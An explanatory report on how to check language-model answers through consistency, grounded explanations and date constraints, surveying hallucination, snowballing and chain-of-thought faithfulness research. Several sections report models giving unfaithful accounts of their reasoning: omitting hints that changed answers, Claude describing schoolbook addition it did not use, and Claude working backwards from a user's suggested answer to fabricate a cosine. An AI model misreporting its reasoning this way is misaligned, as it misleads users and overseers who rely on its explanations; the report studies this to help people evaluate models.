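# Checking a language model's answers through its explanations and dates

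## What agreement and contradiction can show about an answer

A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, at each step adding a continuation that its training made likely. ChatGPT, Claude and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results all run on such models. Their prose reads equally well whether or not their claims have any basis, and a reader often has no quick way to look the matter up. Without looking up the truth, the reader can still run a *consistency check*, which tests whether two or more of the model's statements can all be true. People do this by asking the model to explain its answer, asking it separate questions about its own claims, and testing whether the dates it gives fit together.

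*Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a Google AI Overview answered no when asked whether 2027 is next year. The Overview said that the current year was 2026, next year would be 2028, and the year after that would be 2027, and it linked to several sources. A reader can reject this answer without looking anything up, because years increase one at a time and the answer goes from 2026 to 2028 and then back to 2027. The answer breaks a *date constraint*, a relation that dates must satisfy. Other date constraints are that birth comes before death and that a person's age equals the years elapsed since birth.

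### Why models produce answers that nothing supports

A *hallucination* is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to guessing and give Kalai's own birthday as an example. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the day and month, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

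Language models give false answers partly because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model trained on text that gives someone's birthday once or never learns what a birthday looks like and hardly anything about whose it is. Kalai and colleagues derive a bound on false output by comparing the task of producing valid statements with the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any model that produces statements can also sort them, by accepting whatever it rates as likely enough. They prove that its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. A model can't reliably sort unfamiliar birthdays, because nothing distinguishes each person's one right date from the 364 wrong ones, so false output has to be common. As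 a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to reply "I don't know", but most tests discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A random guess at a birthday has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

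Not all of a model's errors come from guessing. Training text contains myths and outdated claims, which a model can learn as firmly as facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the human ratings that developers use to refine a model as another source of error, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. These errors behave differently from guesses under a consistency check.

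### True, supported, consistent

An answer is *true* if the world is as it describes. It is *supported* if it is backed by material the user gave the model or by something the model reliably learned in training. Otherwise it is *unsupported*, even if it happens to be true. If DeepSeek-V3 had given the right day in autumn by luck, its answer would still have been unsupported. An answer is *consistent* if its statements can all be true together.

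Researchers who study AI Overviews usually check an overview's claims against the pages it cites. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) split overviews into 98,020 single claims and compared each with its cited pages. The pages conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. For another 7.0%, the text that the researchers could retrieve did not address the claim, which may still be true. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of unsupported health advice. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview told her to keep the child awake, which none of its cited pages advised.

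Agnoli and colleagues also scored some 3,500 health overviews against criteria that physicians had written. They found no relation between an overview's score for accuracy and completeness and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported (a rank correlation of .01, where 1 would be a perfect match). This result is limited evidence against citations, because most of the points that overviews lost were for leaving things out, which citations do nothing to prevent. The software that judged support also disagreed with human coders on 19 of 100 statements, which is enough noise to hide a weak link. A faint link did appear on short questions (.06). Still, a reader of these overviews could not have used the citations to pick out the better answers.

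Checking cited pages also tests only half of the definition. A statement that no page supports may still rest on something the model learned in training, which outsiders can't inspect. Repeated questioning is an attempt to test that other half indirectly.

Explanations need a similar distinction. An explanation is *grounded* if the source text supports all its statements, and *faithful* if it reports what led the model to its answer. Agnoli and colleagues raise the possibility that the system produces an overview first and then looks for matching citations. An explanation produced that way could be fully grounded but still unfaithful.

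Consistency is the easiest of these properties to test and the least closely tied to truth. In *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs*, de Wynter, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated the two when they marked texts from nine models by hand. They checked for factual errors against papers and other trustworthy sources, and looked for logical errors within the text alone. For example, the sentence "Alfred Tarski was a Polish-American painter born in Warsaw in 1924" passes a consistency check because it doesn't contradict itself, but Tarski was a logician born in 1901. A second example has Kaiser Wilhelm promising in 1914 to end the war and then, "sixty years later, in 1914", arguing that he wanted to end it. Arithmetic alone is enough to find this error, since sixty years after 1914 is 1974.

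The Tarski sentence passes a check for contradictions partly because it contains so little to compare. Tarski received his doctorate in 1924, the year the sentence gives for his birth. If the model also gave the correct date of his doctorate when asked, its two answers would imply that he graduated in the year he was born.

### What a contradiction proves

If two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false, even if nobody can find out the truth. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) generalizes this to any questions whose true answers must stand in a certain relation. If a model's answers do not stand in that relation, at least one of them is wrong. For example, a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because no team can win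 the cup without doing so. If the model gives a lower figure, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and this is clear before the tournament starts.

Researchers looked for contradictions in the judgements of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, so no human can mark its judgements directly. If a position has no pawns and castling is ruled out, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. In each of these cases, at least one evaluation must be wrong.

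A contradiction shows that at least one answer is false, but it doesn't show which one, and all of them may be false. At most one of the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave could be right, and all three were wrong. Kalai and colleagues found the same pattern across models when they asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. GPT-4o dated it to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 and a Llama model to 2007; the right year was 2001. In both cases, a reader who chose the most plausible answer would have been wrong.

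Repairing a contradiction is risky for the same reason. Changing the second 1914 in the Kaiser sentence to 1974 makes the arithmetic work, but Wilhelm II died in 1941. The edited sentence is consistent but false, and its error is harder to catch than the original one.

The proof also depends on a real contradiction. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that groups repeated answers by meaning, and shows a case where the grouping went wrong. A model was asked several times when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method counted these as different answers and reported a problem, although both can be true. A vague date doesn't conflict with a precise date inside it, and two dates don't conflict if they refer to different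 events that the question didn't distinguish.

### What agreement proves

Agreement between two statements doesn't show whether they are true, because both may come from the same mistake. Inferring truth from agreement requires assuming that invented details vary from one attempt to the next while facts the model has learned stay stable.

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) is an early statement of the assumption that a model's repeated answers will agree on facts it learned well in training and vary on others. Lionel Messi appears often in training data, so a model continuing "Lionel Messi is a" puts most of its probability on one word. With "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many professions, and each new attempt may produce a different one. The method therefore samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them. *HalluScan* (2026) includes a detector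 based on the same assumption. It collects five answers to a question and breaks each into separate claims. For every pair of answers, it divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims in the two combined. Two answers of four claims each, with three in common, score 3/5. The suspicion score is one minus the average over all ten pairs.

The assumption holds when the model is guessing. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, under identical instructions. Such instability is a sign that an answer lacks support, even if it is true, so the right answers in this example deserve no more trust than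 the wrong ones.

Agreement is stronger evidence against guessing when a question has more possible answers. Two blind guesses match half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only about once in 365 tries on a birthday if every day is equally likely, and somewhat more often in practice because models favour some dates. This is one reason to ask for a date or a name when testing a claim. A *verification question* is a short question that tests one claim in an answer. It works best in a *fresh context*, a new prompt in which the model cannot see its earlier answer. If the model can see that answer, it may copy it, and then the agreement is not evidence.

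A model can answer consistently and still be wrong, because some mistakes are *persistent errors*, which it repeats however the user puts the question. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes two versions of Llama 3 that made the same mistake on a medical test question about a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the base version switched between answers, but the version further trained to follow instructions always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Repeated questioning would expose the base version's error but miss that of the second version, which is more dangerous to rely on. The frequency of persistent errors varies greatly by subject.

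Ganesh and colleagues also argue that the usual detectors measure consistency rather than correctness, but their figures support a slightly weaker claim. They tested four detectors on three sets of questions, using 16 openly available models, most of them small and now old. The detectors' average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The scores therefore give some, though patchy, evidence of correctness. A correct answer can also be contradicted by later ones. *SAC3* (2023) describes a model whose first answer was correct but whose later answers, drawn with more randomness, were wrong and conflicted with it. The paper concludes that self-consistency is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for establishing truth.

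Real answers can mix the two kinds of error. Posts on Reddit showed Google's overview answering "no" for well over a week when asked whether 2027 was next year, so a user who asked again would probably have got the same answer. But the explanations differed, with one version giving the current year as 2026 and another as 2025. A check that compared only the yes-or-no answers would have missed the problem.

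### Counting what a check catches

A *flag* is a check's report of a problem. Judging a check requires running it on answers already known to be right or wrong and counting how many of each it flags. The numbers below are invented and describe 100 answers, 20 of which are wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 4 | 76 | 80 |
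| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, 12 out of 16, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the check flags, 4 out of 80, or 5%. Precision and the false-alarm rate are easy to confuse because both involve the 4 correct answers that the check flagged, but they have different denominators, and precision also depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

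Any persistent errors, where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, are among the 8 wrong answers that passed the check. Asking the question more times won't catch them, because the repeated answers don't contradict each other.

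## Checking an explanation against the source and against the answer

A source text can help reveal even a persistent error, because it doesn't contain the model's mistakes. Suppose a user gives a model a contract or a few encyclopedia paragraphs and asks a question about them. If the model also explains its answer, the user can check whether the explanation is grounded in the source and whether the answer follows from the explanation. When the source contains every statement in the explanation, and those statements together imply the answer to the question asked, the answer is as reliable as the source.

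### Running the check

1. Ask the model for its answer and for the facts in the source that the answer rests on.
2. Split the explanation into statements that make one claim each. "Keith Murdoch, born in 1885, established the agency in 1935" makes three: when he was born, that he established the agency, and when he did so.
3. Look for each statement in the source, and flag any that the source contradicts or does not contain.
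4. Cover the answer, work out from the statements alone what it should be, and compare.

*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) includes an example that passes step 3 and fails step 4. Ye and Durrett gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, short biographies of the US president Andrew Johnson and of George Atzerodt, who conspired with John Wilkes Booth, along with two decoys that attached the same dates to other names. When asked which man was older, the model explained that Atzerodt was born on 12 June 1835 and Johnson on 29 December 1808, and then answered Atzerodt. Both dates match the source, but they show that Johnson was more than 26 years older, so the mistake is in the answer.

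Step 3 takes more care than a word search. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) sorted faulty reasoning steps by type and found four ways of misusing a source: adding a claim it doesn't contain, contradicting it, attaching a detail to the wrong person or thing, and reporting that information is missing when it is there. InstructGPT made the third mistake when it gave the manga *Seito Shokun!* 64 chapters. A word search would find 64 in the source, but that number belongs to another title. The figure for *Seito Shokun!* is 24.

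A second model can do this checking, and it does better with a list of error types to look for. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 out of 100 at spotting faulty steps with the list and 68.8 without it, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The best model that Pham and colleagues tested, Gemini-3.1-Pro, scored 81 with the list, on a test set they built from cases where other models had disagreed.

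Exact quotes make an explanation easier to check against its source. Anthropic advises developers who use Claude to have the model copy out relevant passages word for word before it works on a long document. It also suggests having the model find a supporting quote for each claim in its draft and remove any claim that has none. The user can confirm that a quote is real with a text search, but still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

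A checker should give separate verdicts on the explanation and the answer, because a single verdict can mix the two. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, had a DeepSeek model check answers to 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions each need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. With the original explanations, the model accepted every answer as supported. When they changed a name, date or other key detail in each explanation but left the answer and evidence alone, it accepted only 66%. When they then asked for two verdicts, it marked 90% of the answers as supported and only 12% of the altered explanations as sound.

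A false statement can also make later statements wrong. In *CheckRLM*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that named the wrong film director, Jim Abrahams, and then gave a birth date of 25 February 1940. A check at the end corrected the name but left the date unchanged. Their method therefore checks each paragraph of reasoning against retrieved documents before the model writes the next. Someone checking a finished explanation has to recheck everything that depended on the false statement.

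### The 2022 experiments

Ye and Durrett wanted to know whether a bad explanation is a sign of a wrong answer. They tested OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT and text-davinci-002, all long since superseded, on 250 questions from each of three sets:

- A synthetic set, with eight short sentences per question, such as "Kevin is a student" and "Christopher agrees with Kevin". Each question needs two of them.
- Adversarial HotpotQA, which adds misleading paragraphs like the decoys in the Atzerodt example. They picked the questions so that InstructGPT would get about half of them wrong.
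- E-SNLI, where the model reads one sentence and decides whether a second is true, false or neither.

They scored explanations for "factuality", which this report calls groundedness, and for "consistency", meaning that the explanation implies the answer. This is stricter than a consistency check, since two statements can both be true without one implying the other. They scored the synthetic set with simple rules and the other two sets by hand. They did not score groundedness on E-SNLI, where explanations such as "not every person is a girl" rest on common sense rather than the text.

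On adversarial HotpotQA, with the explanation written first, InstructGPT got 62.0% of the answers right. Groundedness matched correctness 80.0% of the time, meaning that the explanation was grounded and the answer right, or the explanation ungrounded and the answer wrong. A reader who trusted every answer would have judged 62.0% of them correctly, and one who trusted only those with grounded explanations would have judged 80.0% correctly. Whether the explanation implied the answer matched correctness only 68.4% of the time. On 250 questions, the published percentages work out to these counts:

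| Reason for the flag | Wrong answers flagged (of 95) | Correct answers flagged (of 155) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is not grounded | 48 | 3 |
| Explanation does not imply the answer | 19 | 3 |

Checking groundedness therefore had a recall of 51%, a precision of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Checking implication had the same false-alarm rate but a recall of only 20%. The precision of the groundedness check was this high because so many answers in the question set were wrong. If only 50 answers in 1,000 were wrong, the check would flag about 25 wrong answers and 18 correct ones at the same recall and false-alarm rate, a precision of 58%.

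Groundedness was the better predictor because the models usually wrote explanations that fit their answers. An explanation that reaches a wrong answer by valid steps must misstate a fact. In one synthetic example, Tiffany calls Nicholas, who is a musician, and Matthew calls Richard, who is a governor. Asked who calls a governor, the model answered "Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor and Tiffany calls Nicholas." The reasoning is valid, so the error can be found only by checking the source. On E-SNLI, 98.8% of InstructGPT's explanations implied the answer. Whether an explanation implied the answer matched whether the answer was correct 62.0% of the time. That equals the model's accuracy, so checking for implication was no better than accepting every answer.

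Together, the two tests could have caught at most 67 of the 95 wrong answers on adversarial HotpotQA, so at least 28 passed both. An explanation can be true to the source and lead to its answer, but address a slightly different question from the one the user asked. The rules for the synthetic set guarded against this by requiring the explanation to use the same verb and profession as the question. The 2026 paper *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* notes that a grounded answer can also leave out some of the items a question asks for. Rereading the question during step 4 helps with both problems.

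On the synthetic set, the researchers also used the check to replace answers. They took InstructGPT's five most probable answers, each with its explanation, and went down the list until they reached a grounded one. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The source sentences in this set follow fixed patterns, so a program can test groundedness by looking for an exact match, which isn't possible with ordinary documents.

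### Explanation first or answer first

A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) describes the cost of the other order: the model commits to an answer before it has written the reasoning that would inform it. Ye and Durrett compared the two orders with plain prompting, where the model gives no explanation. These are the accuracies in per cent:

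| Model and question set | No explanation | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, adversarial HotpotQA | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, adversarial HotpotQA | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002, E-SNLI | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Explaining first helped the strongest model on every set but had mixed results for the weaker ones. Anthropic now recommends it, saying that step-by-step reasoning before the final answer can reveal faulty logic or assumptions. Many current models already reason at length before they reply, so asking for the answer first changes only the order of the visible text.

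Asking for an explanation first can also change the answer. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) put questions about affordable housing to three fairly small models. When the models had to explain before choosing, their choices matched the ones they had made without explaining only 79.4%, 70.3% and 64.7% of the time. These were questions of opinion, so the result doesn't show which order is more accurate. But a user who wants to check an answer they already have should ask for the explanation afterwards, because rerunning the question with the explanation first may produce a different answer and an explanation of that answer instead.

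Whether the answer or the explanation comes first also affects which test catches the errors. On the synthetic set, InstructGPT's explanations implied its answers 95.2% of the time when the answer came first, but only 64.8% when the explanation did. With the answer already fixed, the model made up facts to fit it, and groundedness matched correctness 89.6% of the time. With the explanation first, more of the mistakes were in the step from explanation to answer, so groundedness matched correctness only 66.5% of the time, slightly less than implication did (68.8%). When the two sentences within the explanation were swapped, nearly all explanations implied the answer, whether the answer or the explanation came first, and groundedness matched correctness at least 97% of the time. Since a user can't know in advance where a mistake will be, both tests are worth running.

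### Scoring groundedness automatically

Checking statements by hand is slow, so Ye and Durrett tried a rough substitute based on shared words. For each sentence of the explanation, they calculated the fraction of its words that appear in each source paragraph and kept the highest. The whole explanation gets the score of its lowest-scoring sentence, because one ungrounded sentence makes the explanation ungrounded.

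In one of their examples, the question is the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork for the song "Crestfallen". The model explained that "Crestfallen's artwork is done by Yelena Yemchuk" and that "Yelena Yemchuk is Croatian photographer". If "Crestfallen's" counts as "Crestfallen", six of the seven words in the first sentence appear in the paragraph about the song, for a score of 0.86. Four of the five words in the second appear in the paragraph about Yemchuk, which gives her nationality as Ukrainian, for a score of 0.80. The explanation gets the lower score, 0.80. With "Ukrainian" in place of "Croatian" it would get 0.86, so the mistake that makes the answer wrong lowers the score by only 0.06. A true sentence in other words, such as "Yemchuk comes from Ukraine", would score 0.25.

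A score this weak needs other evidence beside it, so the researchers combined it with the model's own probabilities in a *calibrator*, a small formula that learns from labelled examples how far to trust each:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

For E-SNLI, p lists the probabilities that the model gives to "true", "false" and "neither", and v is the overlap score, the share of the explanation's words that appear in the first sentence. The notation [p; v] means the three probabilities with v added as a fourth number. W is a table of weights with a row for each possible answer, and b holds one constant per answer. W and b turn the four numbers into three scores. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives p̂, three probabilities that add up to 1.

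Take some invented numbers. The model gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40, so it answers "true", and its explanation has a low overlap of 0.2. Suppose training has produced a formula that multiplies each probability by 4 and, for "true" only, adds twice the overlap and subtracts 1. The scores are:

- true: 4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.2 − 1 = 1.4
- false: 4 × 0.10 = 0.4
- neither: 4 × 0.40 = 1.6

Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.39, 0.14 and 0.47, and the answer changes to "neither". With an overlap of 0.9, the score for "true" would be 2.8 and its probability 0.72, so the answer would remain "true".

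A calibrator that used 128 labelled examples raised InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI from 59.4% to 68.5%. A calibrator that used only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so the explanations added about three points. On adversarial HotpotQA, the calibrator adjusted the model's confidence in its answer but couldn't change the answer. The researchers let the model skip the questions it was least confident about and averaged its accuracy over all possible cut-offs. The calibrator raised that average from 64.4% to 68.8%.

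### When two explanations contradict each other

Without a source text, a user can still compare the explanations a model gives for different answers. If two explanations contradict each other, at least one of them is false. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a model answers two questions about the same picture. When asked whether there is an animal in it, the model answers yes, because there is a dog, but when asked whether a husky is visible, it answers no, because there is no dog.

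The contradiction alone doesn't show what went wrong inside the model. Either at least one explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misreports how the model reached its answer, or the model reached at least one answer in a faulty way. Both explanations could be faithful if the model detected the dog while processing one question and missed it while processing the other. Both answers could also be right. If the picture shows a labrador, it contains an animal but no husky, so only the second explanation is false.

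Camburu and colleagues searched for such contradictions in a model trained on E-SNLI. They wrote contradictory versions of each explanation the model gave, trained a second model to propose inputs that might lead to those versions, and ran the original model on the proposed inputs. In one case its explanation was "Snowboarding is done outside" and, for a slightly different input, "Snowboarding is not done outside". Starting from 9,824 test items, they found 540 distinct contradictory pairs and estimated that about 443 came from realistic inputs. They found none in three separate attempts to look through explanations by hand, so a reader who notices no contradiction among a few explanations has little evidence that the model is consistent.

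A newer method, described in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), has a model explain a claim once on the assumption that it is true and once on the assumption that it is false. Take the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the model has learned the correct answer, both explanations should name Canberra. If the model is uncertain, the explanations tend to be hedged and don't give the same fact.

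### Whether the 2022 result holds on current models

The closest recent match is *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, by Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026). They asked each of ten models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1,680 questions about a simulated retailer's records. Another model, which did not see the right answers, then judged whether the records retrieved for each answer supported every claim in it.

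| | Some claim unsupported | All claims supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 5,450 | 4,145 | 9,595 |
| Correct answers | 148 | 7,057 | 7,205 |

As a check for wrong answers, this has a recall of 57%, a precision of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, close to the 51%, 94% and 2% from adversarial HotpotQA. The judge looked at the claims in the answers rather than at separate explanations, so this does not exactly repeat the 2022 test.

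In *PageRecall*, Chauhan (2026) got a different result with Claude Sonnet 5 on 41 multiple-choice questions about machine-learning papers. The pages the system cited supported 25 of its answers, and 22 of those were right. They didn't support the other 16, of which 15 were right. Discarding the unsupported answers would have cut the share of questions answered correctly from 90.2% to 53.7%.

The sample is small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The simulated retailer's records are in no model's training data, so an answer that goes beyond them is probably a guess. With a published paper, a model may have learned the answer in training, or used the right page and cited another, so an ungrounded answer can easily be correct. Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and support from the cited pages in health overviews, which also deal with widely published information.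 Groundedness is a good guide to correctness when the answer can come only from the source.

Long explanations weaken the link further, because they contain more statements and the answer may not need all of them. In the source-facts part of Pham and colleagues' test set, 51.6% of the explanations with at least one faulty step still ended in the right answer, though the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult cases. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored the reasoning of three small models and found flaws behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers. Treating every flaw as a sign of a wrong answer would wrongly flag that share of the correct answers.

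When a statement fails, a checker should therefore remove it and test whether the remaining grounded statements still imply the answer. Zhang and Wu altered one explanation to say that Fiorello La Guardia was mayor of Chicago instead of New York, and their checker rejected the answer even though it was still correct. In the Yemchuk example, however, removing the failed statement about Croatian nationality leaves nothing in the explanation that implies the answer "Croatian".

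## Why a convincing explanation is weak evidence

People often question a model without giving it a source text, so its explanation may be all they have to judge the answer by. An explanation can convince them even if the answer is wrong, both because models write explanations that fit answers they have already given and because people accept an answer more readily when it comes with an explanation.

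### Explanations that fit a wrong answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) describe a case where GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When they asked GPT-4 separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. They use the term *snowballing* for cases like this, where an early mistake leads the model to make further false claims that it would reject if asked about them separately.

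"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" predicts snowballing on questions with two features. First, the model has to state its answer before any reasoning, as it usually does with yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT opened with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96%. Second, the question has to need more steps of reasoning than a model can do while producing a single word. The first word is then often wrong, and the model continues the text from there. After "No", the natural continuation is a reason for "no", whether or not a true one exists.

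To test this, they wrote 500 questions of each of three kinds:

- Is this number prime? (The right answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator from this state attend this college? (Always no.)
- Can a traveller get from one city to another using the 12 flights listed? (Always no.)

ChatGPT got 60% of the answers wrong and GPT-4 83%. From each wrong answer the researchers took the claim that supported it, such as a factor, a senator's college or a flight, and asked the same model about that claim in a new session. The models rejected these shares of their own false claims:

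| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 125 of 339 (37%) | 346 of 374 (93%) |
| Senators | 98 of 153 (64%) | 323 of 435 (74%) |
| Flights | 396 of 410 (97%) | 417 of 442 (94%) |

The paper's headline averages are 67% for ChatGPT and 87% for GPT-4. The ChatGPT average uses a printed figure of 68.6% on senators, which doesn't match the printed count of 98 out of 153. If the count is right, the average is 66%.

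These percentages measure recall but not the false-alarm rate. The numbers were all prime, so the correct reply about a proposed factor was always no, and a model that rejected every factor would have scored 100%. Some errors on the senator questions also persisted across sessions. GPT-4 falsely claimed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. When asked again in a new session, it repeated the claim and added that he graduated in 1917.

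Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But snowballing continued inside the reasoning. GPT-4 still gave 58 wrong answers, and in 55 of them it had made a false claim that it rejected when asked separately. In one answer, ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then used the invented flight in its route.

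These models are old, but *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found a similar pattern in long answers from the Qwen3 family of open models. In the smallest model, 74% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with about 80% after an unsupported claim. In a model about 13 times larger, the figures were 29% and about 50%. The larger model made fewer mistakes, but each mistake was a stronger sign that another would follow. Hard topics could produce this pattern even if one mistake didn't cause the next, since a model that knows little about a subject will get many things wrong. The pattern remained in answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

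The same experiments show a weakness in repeated questioning. Chakrabarti scored false claims with semantic entropy, the measure Farquhar and colleagues use to detect answers that vary in meaning. In a run of false claims, the later ones scored about 30% lower than the first, so they look more stable and are harder to detect this way.

### Whether the explanation gives the real reasons

The usual test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A and never mentions the professor, its explanation has left out something that changed the answer. Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 and argued that models' written reasoning is systematically unfaithful. In 2025, Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and found that they also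 often leave hints out.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models. For every model, question set and type of hint, at least 80% of the explanations failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. They doubt that this proves unfaithfulness, because explanations are summaries and all summaries leave things out. To test this, they generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. When they hid the hint in the formatting of the question, extra attempts made little difference.

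The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations matters to researchers who want to know how models work, but it helps a user less, because the user reads one explanation and doesn't see the other 15.

A user may also see less than the model wrote. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 answers that a misleading hint had influenced, all from open reasoning models. The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning 88% of the time, but in the visible answer only 33% of the time.

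Researchers using hint tests infer a model's real reasons from its answers, without looking at its internal activity. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a simplified copy of the model from parts they could label, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and tested the result by suppressing the corresponding activity in the original model.

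When Claude added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations people have written, but has to develop its own way of doing them.

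Claude's explanation would pass both tests from the previous section because its arithmetic is correct and gives 95, but the model did not reach 95 that way.

In a second, more worrying case, the researchers gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23423, which it can't easily work out, and told it that a person had got a final answer of 4 by hand. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, its working led to that answer instead. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, it calculated 8 whatever answer they suggested.

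Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The two cases show that such mismatches happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested more systematically whether models settle on an answer before explaining it. They predicted the final answers of five small open models from each model's internal activity just before the explanation began. One task was to spot anachronisms in statements about history. Given a random case that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no", the prediction scored the "yes" case higher at least 98.8% of the time for every model. On logic puzzles it did so only 69% to 88% of the time, and these were also the questions where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most.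 Written reasoning therefore seems to contribute more to the answer when a question needs more working out.

### Evidence that explanations are informative

The most favourable recent result comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, to make yes-or-no judgements, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a patient who differed in one or two details, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

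gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers predict 70% of judgements correctly without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carry information about how they decide.

Much of that gain doesn't depend on a model's self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer, the gain fell by only two to four percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%.

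Some explanations made prediction worse. In 6% to 15% of the cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Given a dilemma in which a car would kill either four men or four women, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue into the men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

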